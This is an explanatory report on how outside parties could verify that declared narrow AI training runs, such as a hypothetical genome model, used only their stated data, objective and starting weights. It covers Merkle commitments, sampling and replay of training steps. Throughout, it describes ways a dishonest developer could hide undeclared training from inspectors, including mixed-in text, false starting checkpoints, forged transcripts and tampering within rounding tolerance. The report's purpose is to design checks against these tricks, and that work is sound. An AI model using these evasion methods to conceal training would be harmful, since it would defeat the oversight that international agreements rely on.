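# Verifying the training data and purpose of declared narrow AI training runs

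## Declared narrow training runs and what has to be checked

Verification of a training run means that an outside party checks a developer's claims about how it trained an AI model. It is needed mainly because of proposals to halt or cap the training of the most capable general-purpose systems. These proposals usually contain a carve-out, which permits some training they would otherwise forbid. The carve-out usually covers narrow models, which are built for one scientific or practical domain such as protein structure, weather or medical images. A company or state that wants to use it makes a declared run, stating the data, objective, model and compute in advance, and other parties then have to decide whether to believe the declaration.

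### How a model is trained

A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A large model has billions of them, and training sets their values. The developer cuts the data into tokens, which are small units from a fixed list. A token in text is a word or part of a word, and a token in DNA can be a single letter. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is a formula that expresses the model's error as one number, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that gives equal probability to the four letters of DNA has a loss of about 1.39, and a perfect model has a loss of zero.

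The training program then calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. This is called a gradient step. A large run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times on successive batches of data, and the developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. The long first stage of training, on a very large dataset, is called pre-training. Shorter training afterwards, which adapts the model to a task, is called fine-tuning or post-training.

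Developers can use the same type of network, code and chips to model DNA or English. A model is narrow mostly because of its training data, so an inspector who counts chips or measures their electricity use learns little about which kind of model is being trained.

### The MIRI draft and its carve-out

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty for such a regime. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, which published the draft in November 2025. They write that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

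Article IV of the draft sets its limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run above 10²³. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and runs below 10²² need neither a report nor permission. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach 10²² FLOP in roughly a week and 10²⁴ in two years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than its training compute, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, so the draft limits compute instead.

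Before a run above 10²² FLOP begins, the state must give an international technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve the run in writing, and they check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. The technical body can ask for checkpoints during the run, including the final model, and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

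The one-paragraph carve-out lets the technical body authorise medical technology, self-driving cars, tests of AI safety and anything else that its head, the Director-General, judges to be safe, unless the United States or China vetoes the decision. An authorised activity may receive a presumption of approval between the two thresholds, or permission to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under oversight. Article IV itself contains no test for telling a medical model from a general one.

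The draft spares narrow models because it targets systems that outperform people across all cognitive tasks. Stopping a cancer-imaging model would sacrifice a good deal and do little to prevent such systems. There is also a political reason. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for international AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that reliable checks let permitted work continue, which makes states more willing to join. But permitting narrow training also makes cheating easier to hide, since a large approved run is a legitimate reason to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks.

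### A genome model as the example

Consider a hypothetical genome model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9 trillion tokens of DNA. A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of such a network at

6 × parameters × tokens.

The six comes from counting operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four. The rule leaves out some smaller terms, and for networks that use only some of their parameters on each token, the parameter count includes only the active ones.

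The run would use 6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than twice the limit in the draft, so the run could go ahead only under the carve-out.

Now suppose that 1% of the 9 trillion tokens are undeclared English text. That is 90 billion tokens, or roughly 70 billion words. By the same rule, training the model on them takes about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP. A separate language-training run of that size would exceed the draft's reporting threshold, so the draft would require the developer to report it and to have inspectors on site.

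### The five claims in a declaration

The prover is the party that trains the model and makes the declaration, and the verifier is the party that checks the declaration without relying on the prover's word. A declaration contains five claims, and a prover could lie about any one of them while telling the truth about the rest.

| Claim | What the prover asserts | A false version in the genome run |
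|---|---|---|
| Content | The data are what the declaration calls them | Files labelled as bacterial genomes hold English text, rewritten in the four letters of DNA |
| Completeness | Nothing else went into the training | 90 billion tokens of text appear on no list |
| Starting point | Training began from the stated weights | The run began from an existing language model and not from random numbers |
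| Objective | The run optimised the stated objective | Some steps rewarded the model for writing working software |
| Identity | The model shown is the one the run produced | The prover hands over a clean model and keeps a different one |

The starting point of a run has to be checked as well as its data. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. A "genome" run that began from one of these models would inherit its knowledge of language even if the declared data contained no text. The draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which has the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, so a false starting point would also hide any breach of that limit.

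The five claims cover facts about a run but not its purpose, so someone has to judge from them whether the run served a narrow end. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a verification system for rival states posted on the forum LessWrong, concedes that the intended purpose of a computation can be hard to define in a program.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also separates verifying that a computation is what the prover declared from deciding whether that kind of computation complies with the rules.

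### Why completeness is the hardest claim

A verifier can test the content claim by inspecting a random sample of the declared data. If a few thousand sampled records are all genomes, the list consists almost entirely of genomes. Sampling cannot test completeness, because undeclared data are not on the list. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the provenance of training data among the things a verifier could check now or in the near future. Provenance shows where the listed data came from, but it does not show whether any data were left out.

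A verifier also can't detect a small amount of undeclared text from the size of the run. If the prover swaps 1% of the genome data for text, the number of tokens stays at 9 trillion and the total compute does not change. If the prover adds the text on top, the total rises by 1%. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests that robust auditing of a company's compute logs could achieve an error of about 6%, so a 1% increase would be well within the error.

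The prover can mix the extra data into the declared batches, insert additional steps between two checkpoints, or fine-tune the finished model elsewhere. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for their estimates, 16 H100s would perform the 2.2 × 10²² FLOP in about 16 days. Their draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

A verifier can avoid searching for undeclared data by checking that the declared starting weights, data, data order and code together reproduce the final weights exactly. If they do, there is no step at which other data could have come in. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, defines a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier of the data that produced a given set of weights. Repeating the whole genome run would take another 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so practical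 schemes are designed to use less compute.

Even a perfect proof of this sort covers only one model. It cannot rule out a second model, or a later version of the first, on chips the verifier doesn't know about. Both *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* and the LessWrong draft exclude hidden computing facilities from their scope. This gap is large. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for big sites, and intelligence services can presumably do better.

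### Three kinds of verifier

The evidence needed to evaluate a system depends on who is evaluating it. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes developers who examine a system they fully control from outsiders who must judge a system someone else operates. Outsiders face all the technical difficulties that developers do, and must also account for the possibility that the operator may be dishonest.

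A domestic regulator with full access is in the easiest position, because it can copy the dataset, run the code on its own machines and compel staff to answer questions. It is limited mostly by labour and skill, since no one can read 9 trillion tokens. But a foreign government has little reason to accept its findings, because the regulator may want the national project to succeed.

Under the MIRI draft, an international inspectorate would have supervised access to the data. Its staff may examine all of it, on site or through an approved secure channel, while the prover's side logs what they open and guards against copying. Inspectors may not carry storage devices or data out of the building, so they have to do much of their analysis on the prover's premises. The technical body can refuse the run if the prover does not give sufficient access.

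A rival state trusts neither the prover's hardware nor its software. An inspector who opens a file on the prover's computer relies on that computer to show the file that was really used in training. The prover, in turn, fears that the rival's equipment will steal its secrets. The LessWrong draft assumes that both sides are states with the best hacking capabilities in the world, and it cites a nuclear arms control review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system is free of vulnerabilities. The draft proposes giving the rival only short cryptographic fingerprints of the evidence and letting it demand that the prover open a random sample inside a sealed environment.

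This rival may not need certainty. A state that wants to stay in an agreement has to keep its cheating secret, and the LessWrong draft uses a condition from cryptography for deterring such a state: the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught must exceed the expected gain from cheating. If the loss would be twenty times the gain, a detection probability just above 5% is enough. If the prover believes that a secret general model would bring a decisive military advantage, almost no detection probability below 100% is enough.

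### Where verification of training stands in late 2026

Interest in these tools grew during 2026. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development (Lifland, Halstead et al., *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). After the letter, the hardware firm Amodo published *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which gives three examples of claims worth verifying: that certain chips only run existing models, that the model in use is a particular one that has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. A carve-out for narrow models requires the third kind of verification, which is the least developed.

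Running an existing model (inference) is easier to check than training because the weights stay fixed. A verifier can pick a single answer and have it recomputed from the known weights and a comparatively short input. Training changes the weights at every step, so repeating one step requires a full copy of the model's state at that moment. Training across many machines also normally moves far more data between them than inference does, which a monitor can measure. Checks are still necessary because most chips that run AI models can also train them, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms points out.

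These methods are now at the pilot stage. Amodo is building a system that taps the network of a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips and recomputes work done there. The start-up Lucid Computing operates a testbed of H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers sets the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. Under a carve-out, though, a training detector is useful mainly at sites where no one should be training. At a site with an approved genome run, the detector would go off whether or not the prover is honest, because the approved run is itself training.

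The proposals reflect the same imbalance. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include cryptographic proofs of training and three include rerunning declared work. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that rules based on training compute rely on self-reporting because no technical means of verifying training exists yet, although they argue that one can be built. The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* still lists partial re-execution that holds up against a manipulative prover as an open research question.

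Forecasts of when AI rules could be verified differ widely. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that serious effort could make rules on AI development in data centres verifiable within a few years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates for checks built into the hardware, which ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, still described the available mechanisms as varying in maturity and needing further research and testing.

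## Committing to the training data

The least demanding check on a declared run takes place before training starts. The prover publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the dataset, which makes any later change to the dataset detectable. The prover doesn't have to reveal any of the data.

### Hashes and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter of the file gives an unrelated hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Data archives publish hashes as checksums. ImmPort, a biomedical data archive, advises users to compare checksums to confirm that a downloaded copy is identical to the original.

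A prover could publish a single hash of the whole dataset, but a verifier would then need the whole dataset to check anything. With a Merkle tree the verifier can check one record at a time. Suppose a dataset has four records, r1 to r4. The prover hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one hash is left:

h1 = H(r1), h2 = H(r2), h3 = H(r3), h4 = H(r4)

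h12 = H(h1 + h2), h34 = H(h3 + h4)

root = H(h12 + h34)

H is the hash function, and the plus sign means writing two hashes one after the other. The prover publishes only the last value, the Merkle root.

Suppose the verifier asks for the third record. The prover sends r3 together with h4 and h12. The verifier hashes r3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, r3 was the third record in the committed dataset. The verifier learns nothing about the other records except the two hashes. To substitute a different record, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

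Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to each proof. If the prover in the genome example cuts its 9 trillion tokens into records of 8,192 tokens, it has about 1.1 billion records, and the proof for each takes 31 hashes, or about one kilobyte. Building the tree also takes little compute. At one byte per DNA letter, the dataset fills 9 terabytes, which a processor can hash in five hours at half a gigabyte per second.

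### Why the commitment has to come first

A prover that writes its data list after training can tailor the list to the trained model. Choi and colleagues describe attacks in which someone who knows the current weights makes up training records, or reorders real ones, so that the next gradient step moves the weights in a chosen direction. A prover could use this to construct a clean dataset that appears to produce a model that was trained on other data. If the prover has to commit to the dataset before training, it must choose the records without knowing the weights they will act on. Choi and colleagues also derive the run's random seeds from the dataset's hash. The zero-knowledge design by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang also starts from a commitment made in advance.

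Someone other than the prover must be able to confirm the date of the commitment. The prover can send the root to the verifier or post it on a public ledger. It should also register only one root for each declared run. Otherwise it could publish many roots and later open whichever one suits it.

### Public reference data

Verification is easiest when the declaration names a public scientific dataset. The verifier can download its own copy, compute the root and compare it with the prover's, without seeing the prover's files. If the roots match, the prover committed to the dataset it named. But both sides must start from exactly the same bytes, and some archives make this much easier than others.

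UniProt, a database of protein sequences run by European and American institutes, issues numbered releases and publishes the size and hash of each file alongside the data (UniProt, 2026). The DNA Data Bank of Japan's mirror includes one of these lists of hashes next to the main sequence files (DDBJ, 2026). The hashes use MD5, a function for which attackers can construct two different files with the same hash. IASA's *6.3.25 Integrity and Checksums*, a guideline for sound and audiovisual archives, warns that the simplest cryptographic checksums are now compromised. This matters little for UniProt's own files, because a prover would have to match the hash of a file it did not design, and no practical method for that is known. MD5 would be a poor choice for files the prover wrote itself, because the prover could construct two versions with the same hash.

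The declaration has to name the dataset's release, because "trained on UniProt" could mean two very different datasets. UniProt's *Capturing the Diversity of Life* (2025) announced that from release 2026_01 the main database would mostly keep only representative sets of proteins for each species, which could cut the number of proteins by 43%.

Even consecutive releases of a database can differ in most of their records. Between releases 2026_03 and 2026_04, UniProt (2026) added 332 sequences and updated 25 in Swiss-Prot, its expert-reviewed section, but revised the annotations of 506,048 of the 576,073 entries. If a prover hashed whole entries, about 88% of them would no longer match, although hardly any sequences had changed. The prover should therefore hash the sequences separately from the annotations.

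Many protein models are trained on UniRef50, which groups similar sequences and keeps one representative per group. UniProt notes that group memberships and identifiers may change as new proteins are added. A matching record count is weak evidence that a copy of the dataset is unaltered. For example, the manifest for a repackaged copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, anindya64's *UniRef50 / _MANIFEST.json*, lists 60,315,044 records, exactly the number UniProt (2026) gave for UniRef50 in release 2026_01. But the manifest has no hashes, so someone could replace a million sequences with others of the same length and every number in it would still be correct.

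The Protein Data Bank (PDB) holds experimentally determined structures of proteins and other large molecules. Its main archive changes every Wednesday and keeps only the latest version of each entry. wwPDB, the consortium behind the PDB, has also kept a second archive with earlier versions since October 2017, according to its *PDB Versioned Archive*. A change to the atomic coordinates, the sequence or the chemical description raises an entry's major version number, and other changes raise the minor one. Citing one of the yearly snapshots is simpler for a training run. The snapshot of 1 January 2026 has 246,905 structures and takes up 1,583 gigabytes, according to RCSB PDB's *Time-stamped Copies of PDB and EMDB Archives* (2026). wwPDB's *PDB Archive Downloads* offers inventories with modification dates but no checksums, so a verifier has to download the snapshot and hash it.

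Genome archives also keep old releases. Ensembl, one of the main genome databases, keeps archived databases for at least ten years and has data archives from 2004 onwards. A run with 9 trillion tokens would probably draw on several archives, and the declaration would need a release or snapshot date for each.

It is harder to commit to a fixed version of ERA5, because its recent data can change after publication. ERA5 is an hourly reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and many AI weather models learn from it. ECMWF publishes preliminary data about five days behind real time and overwrites them with the final version about two months after the month in question. The two versions are usually the same. Hans Hersbach of ECMWF wrote in June 2023, in the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis*, that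 recent data had needed correcting only once. But ECMWF's *global reanalysis* lists topics from its forum that include a difference between preliminary and final data for July 2024 and degraded data from January 2025 onwards.

A prover that downloaded the preliminary data may therefore hold genuine files that no one else can still obtain. The files don't always show which version they contain. ERA5 comes in GRIB, a weather-data format whose headers mark the data as preliminary or final, and in the more general netCDF format. ECMWF says that if a netCDF file contains only one kind of data, there is no way to tell which kind it is. In the forum thread *Efficient way to verify that local data matches data on CDS?*, Peter asked for a version string or checksum, knowing no way to check a local copy except to download everything again.

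### What breaks a match

The same weather data can also be stored as different bytes. In 2024 ECMWF switched to a new program for converting GRIB files to netCDF. *Changes to grib to netCDF converter on CDS-Beta/ADS-Beta* describes the resulting changes to the netCDF version, the metadata, the order of the dimensions and some of their names. In *Mismatch between values in old (pre -Sep2024) and new ERA5*, a user who had downloaded the same region and year before and after the switch reported that the values still did not match after renaming the dimensions. Another user recommended downloading the GRIB files and running the old converter, version 2.28.1, which should give a file "almost identical" to the earlier ones. Such a file is good enough for research, but its hash would be completely different from the original's.

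Most provers also process their data before training. They filter out poor records, remove duplicates, crop long records to fit the model and convert everything to tokens. The *Dataset Card for UR50_2021_04* describes a version of UniRef50 with 48 million sequences, prepared for protein language models. In this version, a tag replaces the header of each sequence and the data are tokenized, so its files cannot match UniProt's even if every protein is intact.

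Comparing hashes of individual records still works after filtering and deduplication, which remove some records without changing the rest, as long as both sides hash each protein sequence without its header. The verifier can then inspect only the records that don't match. The comparison fails after cropping or tokenization, because those steps change the records themselves.

### Committing to the preprocessing

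The prover can solve this by committing to the processing as well as the data. It publishes a manifest with the exact release and hash of each source file, the preprocessing script, the versions of the software the script needs, the random seeds, and the Merkle root of the finished dataset. Anyone with the source files can then run the script and check whether the resulting dataset has the same root. This check runs on ordinary processors and needs no AI chips.

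The script has to give identical output on every machine. When a program removes near-duplicates, for example, the copy it keeps can depend on the order in which it reads the files. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) dealt with such problems for a language model whose entire training run outsiders can audit. They work at Gensyn, which builds software for reproducible computation. They combined four public datasets, did no deduplication of their own, and added only three filters: a minimum quality score for educational web pages, a licence and size limit for code files, and the removal of empty documents.

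Their data loader then shuffles the documents, joins them with a separator and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. The order depends only on the training seed and the lists of source files, not on the number of chips. The loader uses the name of each source to set the shuffling. Donaghy and colleagues used SHA-256 for this because Python's built-in hash function gives a different value each time the program starts, which could have changed the order between runs.

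A verifier should run the script on a machine with no network connection and no inputs except the public files, so that everything in the output must come from those files or from the script. The 90 billion tokens of undeclared English in the genome example would take up roughly 400 gigabytes, too much to hide in a script of a few hundred lines. But a short script could generate any amount of artificial material, such as arithmetic exercises or simulated computer programs, so someone also has to read the script.

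### Private and sensitive data

Public archives won't contain the training data for every narrow model. A model for medical images may need scans that hospitals cannot publish, and a drug company may regard its measurements as trade secrets. The prover can still publish a root for such data. It should add a random string to each record before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could guess the contents of a short record and confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

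Inspectors can then read the data on the prover's premises, as the MIRI draft allows. The prover can't show them a cleaned-up copy, because every record they open must come with a valid path to the root. Checking a path takes so little computing that the two sides could agree on a simple device for it. Choi and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement in which the prover discloses only hashes of the data and weights, then supplies the full versions on a secure cluster during verification.

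Cryptography may also let a verifier learn something about the records without reading them. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sharma (2026) considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records but can't prove it without disclosing the records. In Sharma's protocol, the bank publishes a commitment to its authorised records before training, and the company publishes one to its training set. After training, the company supplies a proof that it computed each training step correctly. The proof also shows which training records are in the bank's set. An auditor can check the proof without seeing any of the records.

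Under a carve-out, a group of hospitals could take the bank's role. The group would commit to a set of approved scans, and the prover would show that every training record is in that set. Sharma's membership check adds 20 kilobytes and 4.5 milliseconds per record, regardless of the dataset's size. At that rate, 1.1 billion records would need 22 terabytes and 57 days on one machine, but the work could be split across many machines.

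Proving the training steps is much further from practical use. Sharma's method covers linear and logistic regression, which are far simpler than neural networks. In tests on credit card data with up to 23 features and 256 records per step, each step took the prover about 3 seconds. The protocol uses one kind of commitment for the training proof and another for the membership check, and it assumes without proof that both refer to the same data, so a dishonest prover might train on one dataset and run the membership check on another. Sharma calls fixing this the highest priority for future work.

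### How many records to sample

When nobody can read the whole dataset, the verifier opens a random sample. Let f be the share of foreign records, meaning records that are not what the declaration calls them. One random record is genuine with probability 1 − f, so the chance that n random records miss all the foreign ones is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If a fraction f = 1% of the records are foreign, the chance that 300 randomly chosen records include none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 95%. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes 3/f records, almost regardless of the dataset's size.

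| Foreign share | Tokens in the genome run | Records for 95% confidence | Records for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 billion | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 90 billion | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 9 billion | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 900 million | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The prover must not be able to predict the sample, so the verifier should draw it after the prover has published the root. The verifier should sample by token rather than by record, because records differ in length. In the data that Donaghy and colleagues used, scientific and mathematical documents make up 8% of the tokens but only 1.6% of the documents. A random sample of 300 documents would include about five of them. Picking 300 random tokens and opening the documents that contain them would yield about 24.

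The formula also assumes that the person reading the sample recognises every foreign record. If they spot only half, the verifier must sample about 600 records instead of 300 to find a 1% share. Scientific file formats can hold other kinds of content, so domain experts should check the sampled records and statisticians should test whether the records look like real data of the declared type.

### Data that do not exist when the run starts

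Some training data are created during the run. For example, a weather model may receive new observations every month, or a developer may generate artificial examples. Choi and colleagues extend their method to data that arrive in batches. The prover commits to each batch before training on it, and each batch must be large enough that the prover cannot try every possible order. For a weather model, it would make sense to wait for the final ERA5 data before committing to a new batch.

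If a program generates the data, the prover can commit to the program, its settings and its random seed, and the verifier can then regenerate any record. If another AI model generates the data, the prover also has to commit to that model's weights. That model's own training data then matters too, since a language model could pass on much of its knowledge through the examples it writes.

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case because the model learns from the results of its own attempts, so the data depend on weights that don't exist yet. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning. A prover could still commit to the tasks and the scoring program in advance and record each attempt as it happens, but this would not stop the prover from choosing data to suit the current weights. A carve-out could therefore reasonably treat narrow runs that use reinforcement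 learning more strictly.

### From the dataset to the model

A valid commitment proves that the prover had fixed certain bytes by a certain date, but not that the prover trained on them. Even an honest run may leave out part of the committed data. Donaghy and colleagues, for example, assembled about 450 billion tokens and trained on 400 billion. The root of their dataset would have been the same if they had trained on half of it or none.

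The commitment also does not show that the declared data is complete, since the root would still match if the prover trained on additional, undeclared data. To check completeness, the verifier needs evidence from the training run itself.

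## Re-running sampled training steps

A verifier can link the committed data to the finished model by replay, which means re-running selected training steps and checking that they produce the weights the prover recorded. The prover therefore has to keep a training transcript containing the declared data in training order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints.

### How a replay works

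Suppose the verifier picks step 70,001. It loads the prover's checkpoint from the end of step 70,000 and compares its hash with the one the prover committed to. It then takes the next batch of records in the declared order and checks them against the Merkle root. Next it runs the declared code, which computes the model's predictions on that batch, scores them with the declared loss function, and updates the weights. If the result matches the weights recorded after step 70,001, the step passes.

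The checkpoint has to contain more than the weights. Most large runs use an optimizer, a rule for updating the weights that takes earlier steps into account. AdamW, a common one, keeps two running averages for every weight, and the checkpoint has to include these. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a system for auditing companies that fine-tune models for clients. In that system, checkpoints also hold the state of the random-number generator, the step counters, and the run's place in the data and in the schedule that sets how far the weights move at each step. If any of this is missing, an honest prover can fail the test. In the genome example, a full checkpoint would take up about 400 gigabytes, at two bytes for each weight and four for each running average.

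Replaying a step checks the data and the objective together. If the prover had mixed English text into the batch, or had rewarded the model for writing software, a replay with the declared batch and loss function would produce different weights from the prover's. A false learning rate would also cause a mismatch. But replay can't show whether the declared data are labelled correctly. If files labelled as bacterial genomes contain text rewritten in the letters of DNA, the replay succeeds, because the prover did train on those files. Inspectors still have to sample the records and read the code in case the declared objective contains something it shouldn't.

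Replaying every step would settle the completeness claim for that model, but it would take as much compute as the original training, so practical schemes replay a sample of the steps.

### Proof-of-learning

Replay began as a way to settle disputes about who had trained a model. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) has the developer save checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the batch order, hashes of the data, and the settings. For each pass through the data, the verifier replays the intervals in which the weights changed most. This is because honest steps tend to be small, while a forger who skips the real training usually has to make a large jump somewhere.

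The verifier accepts a replay that ends within a set distance of the recorded weights, because repeating a training run does not reproduce its weights exactly. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-20, for 200 passes through its dataset, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same batches. The second model ended up about 95% as far from the first as an independently trained model would have been. When they replayed one step at a time, the error was about 0.1% of that distance. The verifier therefore has to replay short stretches, each starting from a recorded checkpoint.

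Choi and colleagues recount that other researchers then defeated the scheme by forging transcripts with convenient starting weights, made-up training records, or false checkpoints in places the verifier was unlikely to replay.

Verifying a declared run is also harder than settling an ownership dispute. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to monitor large training runs through their chips, identifies two differences. First, a prover hiding a violation has the real training transcript, which a model thief lacks. Second, a thief gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training the model, whereas a state might pay double the cost of a run to keep a forbidden one secret.

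### Deriving the run from the dataset

The answer of Choi and colleagues is to take away the prover's choice of starting weights and data order. They calculate a seed, s, from the dataset:

s = H(H(d1) + H(d2) + … + H(dn) + r)

Here d1 to dn are the records, H is a hash function, and the plus sign again means writing one value after another. The prover chooses the last term, r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. One public program turns s into the starting weights, and another turns s into the order of the records.

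This blocks the attack in which a prover fabricates records to suit the weights they will act on. Adding such a record changes the dataset and therefore s, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the records. The new record is then no longer applied to the weights it was designed for, so the prover can do no better than guess and try again.

Choi and colleagues support this with an informal argument rather than a proof. It relies on large networks being able to end training with a vast number of different sets of weights. In a simple linear model, every starting point leads to nearly the same result, so the defence fails.

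The seed also lets the verifier check the starting weights exactly, by recomputing them and comparing them with the first checkpoint. Jia and colleagues had used a statistical test of whether the weights looked random, but an attacker could choose weights that passed it. The exact check prevents a trick that Shavit describes, in which a prover reports one long run as several short ones, each "initialised" with the final weights of the one before.

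The seed does not stop a prover from training on additional data. The prover can train on the declared records in the required order and insert other batches between them, and the starting weights will still be correct. To catch this, a verifier must re-run the steps where it happened.

### Runs that start from an earlier model

Many honest developers start from an existing model rather than from random weights. A laboratory might continue training last year's genome model on new sequences, for example. Jia and colleagues handle such runs with a chain of trust, in which the earlier model needs its own verified transcript, and so does any model it started from, until the chain reaches random weights. The verifier records the transcripts it has accepted, so it has to check each earlier model only once.

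Without the chain, the verifier can still confirm that the run started from the stated weights by comparing the first checkpoint with a published file, but it won't know what data and training produced those weights. This is a serious gap for a carve-out, because most publicly downloadable models have no transcript that would pass a replay check. Even developers who publish their data and training code have rarely made their runs exactly repeatable. A simple rule would be to admit only narrow runs that start from random weights or from a model already verified under the same regime.

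### Why two chips get different results

During training, computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order of addition can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer first adds the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

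A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually trains AI models, splits a long sum among thousands of small units and then combines their results. Different types of GPU have different numbers of units and amounts of memory, so they add in different orders. Because the chip rounds as it adds, the order can change the last digits of the result, and these differences grow over many training steps. Most training software has a deterministic mode, but it makes a calculation repeatable only on the same kind of machine. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that the same training run produced different models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, even with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings.

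If a verifier tolerates small differences, as Jia and colleagues did, the tolerance must be wide enough to cover honest rounding errors. A prover can then make dishonest changes within that tolerance at every step, which exact comparison prevents.

### Recording the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues get matching results from two GPUs by calculating with more precision than the model needs. The trainer computes in 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits. The GPUs' results differ in the lowest digits, so rounding usually removes the differences. Occasionally a value is so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds it up and the other rounds it down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

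This method produced identical weights on all pairs of the three GPU types, both in training a 23-million-parameter image model from scratch and in fine-tuning GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter language model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

The size of the logs is the main obstacle to larger runs. Training GPT-2 required about 20 megabytes of logs per 512-token step. At that rate, training on 9 trillion tokens would require about 350 petabytes, and a 40-billion-parameter model would require more because it has more and larger layers. Almost all of this data would go unused, since the auditor in the experiments used the log to correct only 20 to 25 values per step.

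Exact results also make disagreements easier to settle. If an auditor repeats a run and ends with different weights, the two sides compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. In a run of 500,000 steps, 19 comparisons are enough to find the first step where they disagree. A third party then only needs to repeat that step to see who is right.

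### Open-1B

The alternative is to write the software so that every type of chip does the arithmetic the same way. Donaghy and colleagues did this for Open-1B with a library called RepOps, which adds numbers in one fixed order on all hardware. Some chips multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once, while others round twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. It sets extremely small numbers to zero because Apple's GPUs do so by default. It also calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on how a chip divides up the work.

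The machines in a cluster also have to combine their results in a fixed order. During training, 48 GPUs each process part of a batch and then add up the weight changes they computed. In a replay, one device processes all 48 parts in turn and adds the results in the same order.

Donaghy and colleagues trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, which took 27.8 days on 48 H100s. At each step the training program hashed the batch, the weights, the optimizer's averages and the proposed changes. Anyone can download the full state from every 100th step, along with the data, the code and a program for auditing individual steps. The audit program runs on ordinary processors, NVIDIA graphics cards and Apple computers. The training run stopped and restarted several times, and Donaghy and colleagues used the hashes of the repeated steps to confirm that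 the restarts had reproduced the earlier work.

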